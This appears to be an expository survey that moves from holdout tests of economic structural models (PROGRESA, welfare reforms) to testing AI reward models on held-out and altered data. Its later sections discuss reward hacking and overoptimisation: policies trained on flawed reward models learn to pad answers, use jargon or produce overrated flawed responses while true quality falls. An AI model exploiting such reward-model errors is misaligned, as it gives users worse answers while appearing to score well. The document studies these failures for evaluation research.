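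$$c = y + w(1-h) + sh = (y+s) + (w-s)(1-h),$$

so a grant is equivalent to a higher income and a lower child wage.

In Todd and Wolpin's full model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child, and which of their children will go to school, stay at home or, from the age of 12, work for pay. The parents consider the future consequences of these decisions. A child's wage depends on the child's age and sex and on how far the village is from a city, and Todd and Wolpin assume that this distance doesn't affect tastes. They also allow for three types of household, which differ in tastes and earning power in ways the survey doesn't record.

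They estimated the model from the control villages in 1997 and 1998 and from the treated villages in 1997, before the grants began. Then they added the grants to each family's budget, worked out the family's best choices again, and compared the predicted rise in attendance with the rise in the experiment. The table gives both rises in percentage points for children aged 12 to 15, many of whom would otherwise have left school.

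| Children aged 12–15 | Predicted effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| All girls | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 11.5 |
| Girls behind in school | 8.2 to 10.7 | 12.7 to 14.5 |
| All boys | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.1 to 6.8 |
| Boys behind in school | 10.6 to 11.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 |

The predictions vary because the researchers made them for three sets of children: the controls in each of the two years and the future recipients in 1997. They also measured the effect in three ways: against the control villages, against the same villages a year earlier, and against the control villages after adjusting for differences that existed before the grants. The model predicted the effect well for girls as a whole but underestimated it for girls who had fallen behind. For boys, it predicted about twice the measured effect.

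The model's predictions of attendance look more accurate than its predictions of the grants' effects. It predicted that 77.1% of boys in the treated villages would attend school in 1998, and 76.3% did. But it also implied that the grants had raised their attendance by 12.1 points, from 65.0%, whereas 72.5% of boys in the control villages attended without any grant. The attendance prediction was close because the model underestimated attendance without grants and overestimated the grants' effect by almost the same amount.

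The sample was also too small to provide a strong test of these predictions. Todd and Wolpin studied only landless families, which left about 200 children of each sex in each group. The attendance rates imply a standard error of more than four points for the measured effects, even before accounting for similarities between children in the same village. The comparison with the control villages gives an effect of 3.8 points for boys, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −4 to 12. That range includes zero and all the predictions for boys in the table. In the full sample, which includes families with land, the measured effects for boys were larger and similar to those for girls, so the model may have been less wrong about boys than it appears.

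The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), concludes that the predicted effects track the experimental ones and then uses the model to look for a better programme. Almost all children attend school until fifth grade, so the grants for the early grades mostly just add to family income. According to the 2003 calculations, ending those grants and raising the later ones by 43% would increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter at a similar cost. The experiment can't confirm this because every eligible family was on the same grant schedule.

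### Choosing which data to withhold

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, fitted a model to boys in both the treated and the control villages. They wanted to relax the assumption that a peso of grant encourages school exactly as much as a peso of wages discourages it. An extra peso may be worth more to a family when the child is at school than when the child is working, and this difference can be estimated only from data that include families with grants. They estimated that a peso of grant had about four times the weight of a peso of wages. A test rejected equal weights, with a statistic of 30 against the usual threshold of 3.84.

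The experiment raised boys' enrolment by 5.0 points on average. A model fitted to the control villages alone, with equal weights, predicts an increase of 3.1 points, which is more than a third too low. The model fitted to both groups gives 4.7, but this is not a prediction of withheld data because the fit used data from the treated villages. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that the assumption of equal weights may also explain Todd and Wolpin's poor results for boys. But those predictions were too high, not too low, so the assumption can't be the whole explanation.

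Attanasio and colleagues also found that the programme raised child wages by about 6% in the treated villages, because fewer children were looking for work. A model of a single family's decisions would not predict this rise, however well it described the family's preferences.

Fitting a model to both the treatment and control groups makes it richer but leaves no experimental data to test it. When an intervention introduces something new, a researcher can sometimes keep data for testing by withholding the control group instead of the treatment group. Suppose people dislike being seen to live on welfare. Only the behaviour of people who have been able to claim it can show how strong that feeling is, so a model fitted to people without the programme would predict too many claims. Todd and Wolpin point out in their survey that a researcher could fit the model to the people offered welfare and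 use it to predict how much the control group works.

Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan did something similar in a 2012 paper on teachers in rural India. A charity ran an experiment in 120 schools and, in a random half of them, tied teachers' pay to attendance, which teachers proved with photographs from a tamper-proof camera. Their pay rose by 5% for each day they worked above 20 in a month and fell by 5% for each day below 20, up to ten days. The researchers fitted a model to these teachers, removed the incentive from the model, and used it to predict the attendance of the control teachers, who received a flat salary.

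The holdout also helped the researchers separate the effect of the camera from that of the pay. If the camera itself had raised attendance, the model would have predicted too much attendance among the controls, who had no camera. The prediction was accurate, so they concluded that the camera had little effect of its own. They then used the model to design a pay scheme that would achieve the same attendance for 22% less. However, they had also used the control group to choose between several versions of the model. The accurate prediction is therefore weaker evidence, because with enough versions one may succeed by chance, and because two versions did about equally well.

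When an experiment has several treatments, researchers can fit a model to some and test it on another. In one housing experiment, some poor families in Boston received rent vouchers that were at first valid only in areas with little poverty, others received vouchers valid anywhere, and a control group received none. Sebastian Galiani, Alvin Murphy and Juan Pantano modelled how families choose where to live, fitting the model to the control group and the families with restricted vouchers. The model successfully predicted the moves of the families with unrestricted vouchers.

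### When the predictions failed

A model can fit the data used to estimate it very well and still predict badly, as Choi found in 2018 with two experiments on American welfare reform. Under the usual rules, people on welfare lost a dollar of benefit for every dollar they earned. The experiments reduced this loss to 62 cents in Minnesota and 75 cents in Vermont. Choi fitted six models of work and welfare to Minnesota's control group. Some, especially those with a fixed cost of going to work, closely matched how much people in that group worked and how many claimed welfare.

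The models predicted the reforms' effects poorly. In Minnesota, hours of work fell substantially, but the models predicted a small fall or a rise. In Vermont, the reform did not change welfare use, but the models predicted an increase. Letting people keep more of their earnings makes each hour of work pay better, but it also raises their income, which may lead them to work less. The overall effect depends on how strong each response is. Nobody on welfare in the control group kept 38 cents of an extra dollar, so a good fit to that group was probably little evidence of how strong each response would be.

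Random assignment made the two groups in Minnesota alike, so the failure there must come from the models. The failure in Vermont is harder to interpret, because the state's residents or job market may have differed from Minnesota's. Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith tested a job-search model against a Canadian experiment that topped up the earnings of long-term welfare recipients who found full-time work. They set the model's parameters separately for two provinces, using only the control groups. The model predicted the rate at which people moved into work very well in British Columbia, but overestimated it in New Brunswick.

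In a study published in 2013, Manuela Angelucci and Orazio Attanasio asked whether a standard model could have predicted PROGRESA's effect on diet after the programme reached Mexican cities. The model was an Engel curve, which relates the share of a household's spending that goes on food to its total spending. Among households without the grants, those that spent more in total spent a smaller share on food. The extra money should therefore have reduced the food share, but the share rose. This was not a randomised experiment, so the researchers compared recipients with similar households in places without the programme. When they estimated the curve for the treated households before and after the programme, they found that it had shifted, although a curve that described stable preferences should have stayed the same.

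The researchers suspected the assumption that a household decides as if it were one person. PROGRESA pays its grants to women, and a woman with money of her own may have more say in what the household buys. If so, the curve should not shift in households headed by single women, who have no partner to bargain with. They found that it was stable in those households, which supports their explanation, although a shift is harder to detect in a smaller group. Because the failed prediction alone didn't identify the faulty assumption, they had to propose a cause and then find households in which it was absent.

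### Random and nonrandom holdouts

When researchers test a model on a randomly withheld part of the data, as developers of reward models usually do, the people in that part faced the same conditions as those in the rest. Such a test can show that a model has fitted accidents of the sample, but not how it will perform when conditions change. Choi's best models would probably have passed a test on more control families in Minnesota, because those families faced the same welfare rules.

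In *Exploring the usefulness of a nonrandom holdout sample for model validation*, Keane and Wolpin (2007) deliberately withheld data that differed from the rest in the respect their model was meant to forecast. They wanted to forecast the effects of large changes in American welfare benefits, which varied from state to state. They fitted a model of work, childbearing and welfare use to women outside Texas and used it to predict the behaviour of women in Texas, where benefits were much lower. They judged its forecasts plausible, and more plausible than those of a purely statistical model.

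When a model fails on a holdout like Texas, however, it is hard to tell why. The model may be wrong about how women respond to benefits, or women in Texas may differ from women in the other states for unrelated reasons. Withholding one arm of a randomised experiment avoids this problem, because the groups differ only in their conditions. But experiments are expensive and usually try a single change, while existing differences between states can be larger than any that an experiment would create. Either type of holdout tests only the kind of change it contains, so a model that correctly predicts the effect of lower benefits in Texas could still be wrong about a work requirement.

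### Why withhold data at all?

Data withheld from fitting can't improve the estimates. In principle, someone who states their beliefs honestly before seeing the data, and then updates them correctly, should use all the data both to estimate each model and to compare models. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013) accept this in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, but ask what happens under data mining, their term for modellers repeatedly adjusting their models until they fit.

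They imagine a government that has tried one level of school subsidy in an experiment and wants to predict the effect of another. It hires two modellers and rewards each according to how well their model fits. Each model has the form

$$y_i = x_i\beta + s_i\theta + u_i, \qquad \theta=\beta,$$

where $y_i$ is a child's school attendance, $x_i$ a characteristic of the family, $s_i$ the subsidy and $u_i$ random noise. The two models use different characteristics. Setting $\theta$ equal to $\beta$ links the effect of the subsidy to the effect of the characteristic, much as Todd and Wolpin linked grants to wages. If the link is right, differences between families help to estimate the effect of the subsidy.

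Dropping the link improves the fit, because the model then has one more parameter to adjust. A modeller who has all the data and is rewarded for fit will therefore drop it. The estimated effect of the subsidy then comes almost entirely from the difference in average attendance between the treated and control groups, which the government could have calculated without a modeller. Statistical penalties for complexity don't prevent this, because they apply only to the final version of a model, not to the earlier versions the modeller tried.

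Under the alternative scheme, the government withholds some of the attendance data. Each modeller states a probability distribution for the effect that the full experiment will show, and receives a reward equal to the log of the probability they gave to the actual result. Modellers maximise their expected reward by reporting their true beliefs. For example, a modeller who believes that there is an 80% chance of a positive effect can expect a reward of −0.50 by saying so and −0.64 by claiming to be 95% sure. After scoring the predictions, the government releases the withheld data and the modellers re-estimate their models on the full dataset.

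In Schorfheide and Wolpin's numerical example, half of the 1,000 people in an experiment receive a subsidy of 2, and the government wants to predict the effect of a subsidy of 4. Schorfheide and Wolpin measure how much the expected squared error of the prediction exceeds that of an ideal, honest analysis of all the data. The excess was about 9.5 when the modellers saw all the data and much smaller with a holdout. It was smallest when the modellers saw only the treated group or only the control group, and the government withheld the other half of the data. The modellers' estimates were imprecise if they saw too little data, but it was hard to tell which model predicted better if the government withheld too little.

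The holdout helped mainly by removing the incentive to drop the link between $\theta$ and $\beta$. Surprisingly, the improvement did not come from picking the better model. Even with the best split, the holdout picked the model favoured by the ideal analysis only about 65% of the time, averaged over possible effect sizes, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The data-mined models came out in almost the right order, but their estimates were poor.

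This result comes from a very simple example with one particular form of data mining, and it assumes that the modellers can't see the withheld data. In practice, researchers who run these tests usually have the data for both groups, so readers have to trust that they didn't use the withheld data while building the model. Schorfheide and Wolpin knew of no government that had used a holdout to choose between models. Since researchers have mostly tested their own models and chosen which results to publish, the published record probably looks better than a complete one would.

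### The dispute over structural models

Many economists would rather rely on experiments than on models of this kind. In an influential 1986 study, Robert LaLonde tested whether standard non-experimental methods could reproduce the effect of a job-training programme, as measured by a randomised experiment. Their estimates varied widely and were often far from the experimental result. In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke wrote that economics had undergone a "credibility revolution", as researchers increasingly turned to experiments and to natural experiments, in which events outside the researchers' control separate people into comparable groups.

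Economists on this side of the dispute object to the assumptions in structural models. Theory rarely determines the mathematical form of a utility function or the distribution of its random part, and researchers choose these partly to make the computation manageable. Choi's results show that the objection is serious, since several sets of assumptions fitted the control group well but predicted the effects of the reforms poorly.

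Defenders of structural models reply that an experiment measures only the effect of the programme that was tried. PROGRESA had a single schedule of grants, because Mexican law forbade offering different ones to eligible families, and the experiment lasted only two years. Estimating the effect of another schedule, or of ten years of grants, requires extrapolation. Todd and Wolpin point out that extrapolating without a structural model also requires assumptions about mathematical form, and that researchers often try several versions of those assumptions too. LaLonde's results don't settle the question either, because he tested ways of measuring the effect of an existing programme from data on its participants, whereas structural models can make predictions before a programme has any participants.

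A holdout test partly answers the objection, because critics can check what the assumptions imply without accepting them. It does not show how far the model can be trusted beyond the case tested. A model that correctly predicted the response to PROGRESA's actual grants might still be wrong about grants twice as large.

Isaiah Andrews, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro have proposed judging structural studies by their transparency. They consider a reader who has to make a decision but doubts one of the researcher's assumptions. A study is more transparent the closer its published statistics bring her to the decision she would make with the full dataset. They use PROGRESA as an example. If the experiment shows that grants hardly affect younger children's attendance but raise older children's, a reader can see without a model that moving money from the younger to the older children should raise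 overall attendance.

Stéphane Bonhomme replied in 2020 that transparency in this sense helps readers see how assumptions affect the estimates, but is much less help in judging whether predictions beyond the range of the data are reliable. He recommended holdout tests as a complement. Todd and Wolpin agree, and argue that even the PROGRESA example depends on such a prediction, of how older children would respond to larger grants than any family had received. No obvious summary of the experiment shows that response.

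Both structural models of PROGRESA predict that shifting grants from primary to secondary school would increase schooling, even though the models make different assumptions and were fitted to different data. Attanasio and colleagues report that by 2010 the Mexican government was piloting two versions of the programme with no primary school grants and larger secondary school grants, which could test that prediction directly.

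## Which held-out predictions would test a reward model?

Developers of reward models usually test them on random holdouts, which come from the same judges, prompts and language models as the fitting data. Any quirk of the data therefore appears in both parts, and a reward model that has learned the quirk raises its score on the holdout.

### What a random split leaves untested

Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons, has supplied training data for many leading reward models. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in about 30% of it, mostly mathematics and code, every rejected response contains a stray formatting marker that no accepted response has. A reward model could get all of those comparisons right from the marker alone. If it also got 70% of the others right, its accuracy on a random holdout would be 79%. Removing the markers would lower its accuracy to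 64% if it had learned nothing else about mathematics and code, because it would then be guessing on those comparisons.

Qualities that people really care about can cause the same trouble when they usually occur together. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) defined a true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label pairs of responses from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They trained reward models on samples with different correlations between the two qualities. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training sample and on pairs with a negative correlation.

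| Correlation in training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column, which corresponds to a random split, hardly changes, while the last column falls by almost seven points. The correlation doesn't explain the whole gap between the columns, which is already 4.8 points when the training data have no correlation. Pairs in which one response is more truthful and the other more obedient are probably closer in true reward, and so harder to rank. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so a developer who used the data unaltered would be near the third row.

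A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which quality a reward model has learned. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers about mitochondria, one correct and short, the other wrong and long. A reward model scored the correct answer higher, which could reflect a preference for correctness, brevity or both. The researchers trained small classifiers to recover six such qualities from reward models' internal representations. But in the easier version of this test, a 13-billion-parameter chat model that had never been a reward model averaged 73.5%, against 74.4% for a reward model of the same size. A network can evidently contain information about correctness without using it to score answers.

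### New policies, prompts, judges and dates

A developer can withhold comparisons by source instead of at random. For training, the most relevant holdout consists of responses from a later or more heavily trained policy, since the reward model will have to score them. The developer freezes the reward model, generates new pairs from that policy and asks people to judge them. Poor predictions of those judgments would suggest that the policy has changed too much for the reward model to score its responses reliably.

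In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) may have run into this problem when they compiled their data. An older reward model, ArmoRM, often gave higher scores to responses from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 than to those from 70-billion-parameter versions. They blamed a shift in the distribution of responses and subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores. They may have been right, but the models had also answered different prompts, and scores from different prompts may not be comparable. A few hundred human judgments of both models' answers to the same prompts would have shown whether ArmoRM's scores for the small model were too high.

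Testing a reward model on new kinds of prompt, such as a withheld language or subject, shows whether it has learned something general about good answers. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) varied the prompts, the responses or both, which helps to locate a failure. But accuracy may also drop because people disagree more about the new prompts, so a drop alone doesn't establish a failure. Suppose a reward model's accuracy is 72% on everyday questions and 63% on medical ones. If a second reward model, fitted to medical comparisons, reaches only 64% on the medical questions, the first has probably lost little accuracy by moving to a new subject.

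When testing a reward model on a new group of judges, the developer has to watch for confounding, in which a third factor affects both what people judge and how they judge it. Users often write the prompts whose answers they compare. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. If a developer held out all the comparisons made by nurses, the model could fail to predict them because the nurses had different tastes or because they asked different questions. Assigning prompts to judges at random removes this ambiguity.

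Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also measured how much confounding can reduce a reward model's accuracy. They used a dataset in which some judges wanted helpful answers and others wanted harmless ones, with synthetic labels for combinations that nobody had judged. When the judges' aim always matched the type of prompt in training, accuracy on mismatched combinations was just under 55%, even though the reward models received the judge's aim as an input. Two modified designs did better when the training data contained some mismatches, but neither fixed the problem when it contained none.

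Comparisons collected at a later date differ from the training data in several ways at once. Some correct answers change. "Jacob Zuma" was the right answer to the question of who was South Africa's president in January 2018, but it was wrong a month later. Tastes, users and language models change too. A holdout of next year's comparisons therefore resembles real use more closely than other holdouts do, but its failures are the hardest to explain.

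### Turning scores into predicted choices

A more demanding test than accuracy compares the predicted frequency of each choice with the actual frequency. To pass, the reward model must be calibrated, meaning that in comparisons where it gives one response an 80% probability of being chosen, judges choose that response 80% of the time.

Suppose the reward model predicts that judges will choose a response 80% of the time, but they choose it only two thirds of the time. A score gap of 1.39 corresponds to 80%, and half that gap to 67%, so the developer could correct the prediction by dividing every gap by two. This leaves all rankings, and therefore pairwise accuracy, unchanged. The developer should estimate the divisor from ordinary comparisons that are not used to fit the model or to run the final test.

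Analysts usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They group comparisons by predicted probability, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. If half the predictions are 60% and come true 55% of the time, while the other half are 90% and come true 75% of the time, the error is 10 percentage points. Mistakes can cancel within a group, so the error can be low even if the model overrates padded answers and underrates blunt ones. Good calibration on ordinary comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions about padding.

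### Padding as a treatment

In an invented example, a developer pads the answers to 500 prompts with repetition and empty phrases. The calibrated reward model gives each padded answer, on average, a 62% probability of being preferred to the original. Five hundred new judges then compare one pair each, with the two answers in random order, and choose the padded version 48% of the time.

The prediction plays the same role as Todd and Wolpin's forecast of school attendance, with padding in place of the grant. The standard error of the judges' share is $\sqrt{0.48\times 0.52/500}=0.022$, so the gap of 14 points is about six standard errors. The scale of the scores can't explain the gap. A larger divisor would move the predicted 62% towards 50%, but a divisor large enough to bring it close to the judges' share would also move the model's correct predictions for ordinary comparisons towards 50%.

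The number of judges affects the standard error, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If 50 judges had each compared ten pairs, and any two choices by the same judge had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be 0.031 and the gap about 4.5 standard errors. That is still a clear failure, but in a smaller study the larger standard error could change the conclusion.

Training can turn this error into a large change in behaviour. If the score gap is the same for every prompt, 62% corresponds to a gap of 0.49 in favour of padding. Suppose the starting model pads 5% of its answers and $\tau=0.1$. Training on the reward model would raise that share to about 88%, whereas training on a reward that matched the judges' choices would lower it to about 2%.

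### Changing only the intended feature

The result shows the effect of padding only if nothing else changed. Judges may like a longer answer because it also contains a useful new fact, or reject it because it contains a new mistake. Language models usually do the rewriting, and they often make changes beyond those requested.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos without being asked. When it rewrote the review again to restore the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the change of letter did not explain the rise. Reber and colleagues therefore compare the two rewrites, which both have the same unintended corrections.

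This works if the unintended changes are similar in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature under study. The first condition is doubtful for length, since a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. Reber and colleagues' method gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses. They concluded that much of the reported length bias may come from how people measured it.

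Stricter instructions help only if the rewriter follows them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for instance, tells its rewriter to make no changes beyond those specified. A developer could also create a third version of each answer, reworded but not padded. If judges prefer the original to this version, they dislike something about the rewriting itself. Other people who don't know the study's purpose could list the facts in each version, so the developer can check that padding added none.

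Sometimes length and quality are too closely linked to separate in this way. In 99.3% of the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one designed to be better. Twelve annotators returned to judge 300 pairs with the lengths reversed, but the analysis still could not separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance, because shortening a good answer may remove some of what made it good.

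### What altered responses have revealed

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest real counterpart to the padding case. It used Reber and colleagues' method to make responses longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 response pairs per feature. On average, reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. The models disagreed with people least about lists, which they scored highly and people also liked.

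Part of the 39.4% must come from the judges. If each judge has a 60% chance of preferring the original, the majority of three will prefer it only 65% of the time, so even a reward model that always ranked the original higher would disagree with 35% of the verdicts. Counting which version scores higher also ignores the size of the gap between the scores. In the padding case, if 62% of judges would choose each padded answer, the reward model could score every padded answer higher and still predict that share correctly. Some of the rewrites also changed more than they were meant to. One lengthened answer about exercise added examples of aerobic activities and a recommended duration of 30 minutes.

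Still, the failures for jargon and vagueness look too large to explain away, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found a plausible source in a sample of the Skywork data. When only one of two responses used jargon, it was the recorded choice 54.4% of the time. They then trained the reward models on extra comparisons in which the response with the added feature lost. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose slightly for lists and flattery. RewardBench scores barely moved, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have missed these changes.

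Changes that should not affect which response is better are easier to test, because they need no new judges. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, every correct solution puts its answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The reward model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

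Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. It was less accurate than a standard model on ordinary chat questions (90.5% against 93.6%) but more accurate after the alterations (82.6% against 78.3%). Some of the alterations are odd, and automatic paraphrases can change the meaning, so not every drop in accuracy is an error by the model. The drop after the format swap is harder to justify, because the swap doesn't change the mathematics.

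Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, went further and deleted the question. They studied reward models trained to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems, not to predict preferences. The models ranked solutions in much the same order without the question. When they chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% when no reward model was used.

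They conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent more than whether it answers the question. But a worked solution usually reveals most of its question, and a human marker might also rank solutions fairly well without seeing it. With a weaker language model and a different reward model, deleting the question had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 35.2% to 32.2%. Attaching the wrong question lowered it to 24.0%, slightly below the 24.8% achieved without any selection, so that reward model was clearly using the question when it had one. A better test would pair a polished answer to a different question with a plain answer to the right one, and use the reward model to predict how often people would choose each.

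Altered responses can also expose social bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, including some trained with DPO. In one test, the sentences in each pair differed only in a pronoun, and a leading Skywork model scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs. In another, it scored a stereotypical continuation above an anti-stereotypical one in 64% of pairs about gender but only 40% of pairs about religion. Over all the pairs, the figure was 51%, which looks neutral only because the biases cancel.

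Among the 24 models with RewardBench scores, higher scores went with better accuracy on questions about safety and morality (rank correlation 0.80) and with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37, which could be chance). The correlations for race and religion arose mostly because some families of base model did better than others on both measures, and they disappeared within families. Results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence reduced the Skywork model's figure from 73% to 61%. The study supports testing for each bias separately, but it doesn't show that improving a reward model's benchmark score reduces or increases any bias.

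### Leaked questions and repeated attempts

A holdout is no longer held out if its contents leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination. The team behind RewardBench told Liu, Zeng and colleagues that thousands of prompts in the Skywork data might overlap with the benchmark. A search for shared runs of at least seven words found 5,402 such prompts. The suspected cause was that the language model that generated part of the data had itself been trained on the benchmark's prompts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed the overlapping pairs from that part, which left 445 matching prompts, and retrained their models.

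Surprisingly, the scores rose, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the removed pairs reflected different preferences from the benchmark's. The pairs also came from the same source as the stray formatting markers, so removing them may have helped by reducing the amount of flawed data. Overlapping prompts make a score harder to interpret, even though they don't always inflate it. The problem is common, and the same search found 15,349 overlapping prompts in another popular dataset.

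Developers can also overfit a benchmark without training on it, by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores, and the best two scored 93.8 and 93.7. With about 3,000 test pairs, the standard error of each score is about 0.4 points. If eight equally good versions had independent errors, the best would beat their average by about 0.6 points through luck. Versions tested on the same questions share some of their errors, which reduces this effect, but a public leaderboard attracts far more than eight attempts, which increases it. After the data was filtered further, unreleased versions of the Skywork models scored 96.8 and 95.5, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues said they could not tell whether this was overfitting or real improvement.

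*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on different public datasets. One trained on the Magpie-Air dataset scored 87.8 on RewardBench, 11 points above one trained on Tulu 2.5 data, but the Tulu model did better on five of six newer benchmarks, all except RewardBench 2. This reversal suggests that RewardBench scores depend on something specific to that benchmark, whereas lower scores on newer benchmarks may only mean that those benchmarks are harder.

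### A test set that stays withheld

To rule out these problems, someone other than the developer would have to write new prompts and keep them private, including from outside companies whose models might later train on them. The developer would submit a finished reward model, with its calibration fixed, before anyone collected the judgments. The organisers would generate responses from current policies, alter some of the responses, assign the pairs to new judges at random, and score the model's predicted probabilities once. Schorfheide and Wolpin's argument for holdouts depends on this separation between the developer and the test data.

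Such a test would need only about 780 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point error in a predicted share at the 5% significance level. However, each kind of alteration or group of judges would need its own sample of that size, and several judgments from the same person would provide less information than the same number from different people. The organisers would also have to replace the questions regularly, because once a developer has learned that a reward model overrates padding and has retrained it, only new padded answers can show whether the repair extends beyond the old ones.

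## Does a good score foretell what training on the reward model produces?

Developers build reward models to train policies and select outputs, so the most direct test is to use the reward model for one of these purposes and measure the result without relying on its scores. Economists have run similar experiments with companies willing to base decisions on an economic model.

In *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics* (2011), Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair studied an American contact-lens manufacturer that paid its salespeople commission on sales between a quarterly quota and a ceiling. They used three years of records on 87 salespeople to estimate how the salespeople traded pay against effort. Their model implied that people eased off once they reached the ceiling, or when a good quarter would earn them a higher quota, and that the firm would do better without quotas or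 ceilings. The firm adopted a plan along these lines. Salespeople changed their behaviour as the model had predicted, and revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year. This compares revenue before and after the change with no control group, so changes in the market may explain part of the rise.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Misra reported a cleaner test in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website, charged small businesses $99 a month. It offered new customers randomly chosen prices between $19 and $399, and Dubé and Misra fitted a demand model to the customers' decisions. The model forecast that the best single price would raise profit by 55%, and prices tailored to each business by 86%. In a second experiment, ZipRecruiter randomly offered other new customers $99, $249 or a tailored price. Compared with the $99 price, revenue per customer was roughly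 two thirds higher at $249 and more than four fifths higher with tailored prices.

Both firms could measure the outcome in dollars, but the choice of outcome still mattered. Dubé and Misra estimated that tailored prices left customers worse off in total, although more than 60% of them benefited. The quality of an AI system's answers has no unit like the dollar, so a developer who runs a policy experiment also has to decide who will judge the answers.

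### Weaker and stronger pressure on the score

Best-of-N sampling optimizes the score fairly weakly. It leaves the language model unchanged and can only return outputs the model already produces. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of its output distribution from the starting model's is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for 16 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Beyond that, doubling N doubles the computation but adds only about 0.7 to the divergence.

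Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can make a very rare response common, so a reward model error that hardly affects best-of-N selection can dominate training. Suppose the starting model gives a certain kind of answer once in a million tries. That answer will appear among 16 candidates about 0.0016% of the time, so best-of-N will almost never select it. But if the reward model mistakenly scores it 1.4 points above the alternatives and $\tau=0.1$, full training multiplies its odds by about 1.2 million, and the policy gives that answer more than half the time.

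### Why quality can fall while the score rises

Suppose a reward model's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The model then ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If it picks the best of 16 responses, the winner's score is on average 2.50 above the mean, but its quality is only 1.25 above. The other half of the apparent gain comes from picking responses whose errors happen to raise their scores. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's quality averages 2.29 above the mean. Errors of this kind make the score overstate the improvement, but choosing from more candidates still improves quality.

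Now suppose that one response in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model badly overrate the response, such as an impressive but invented source. These responses score 10, although their quality is 2 below the mean.

| Candidates | Chance that one has the flaw | Average quality without flawed responses | Average quality with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.41 |
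| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −0.42 |

Selection now improves quality up to a point and then ruins it. Pairwise accuracy falls only from 75.0% to 74.9%, a change no ordinary benchmark would detect.

This effect is called overoptimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised increasingly hard for the smaller models' scores and tracked how the gold model's score changed.

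The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. If the peak came at 1,000 candidates, the gain would disappear only at about 50 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates and then checked it with up to 60,000, so they made a real forecast outside the fitted range.

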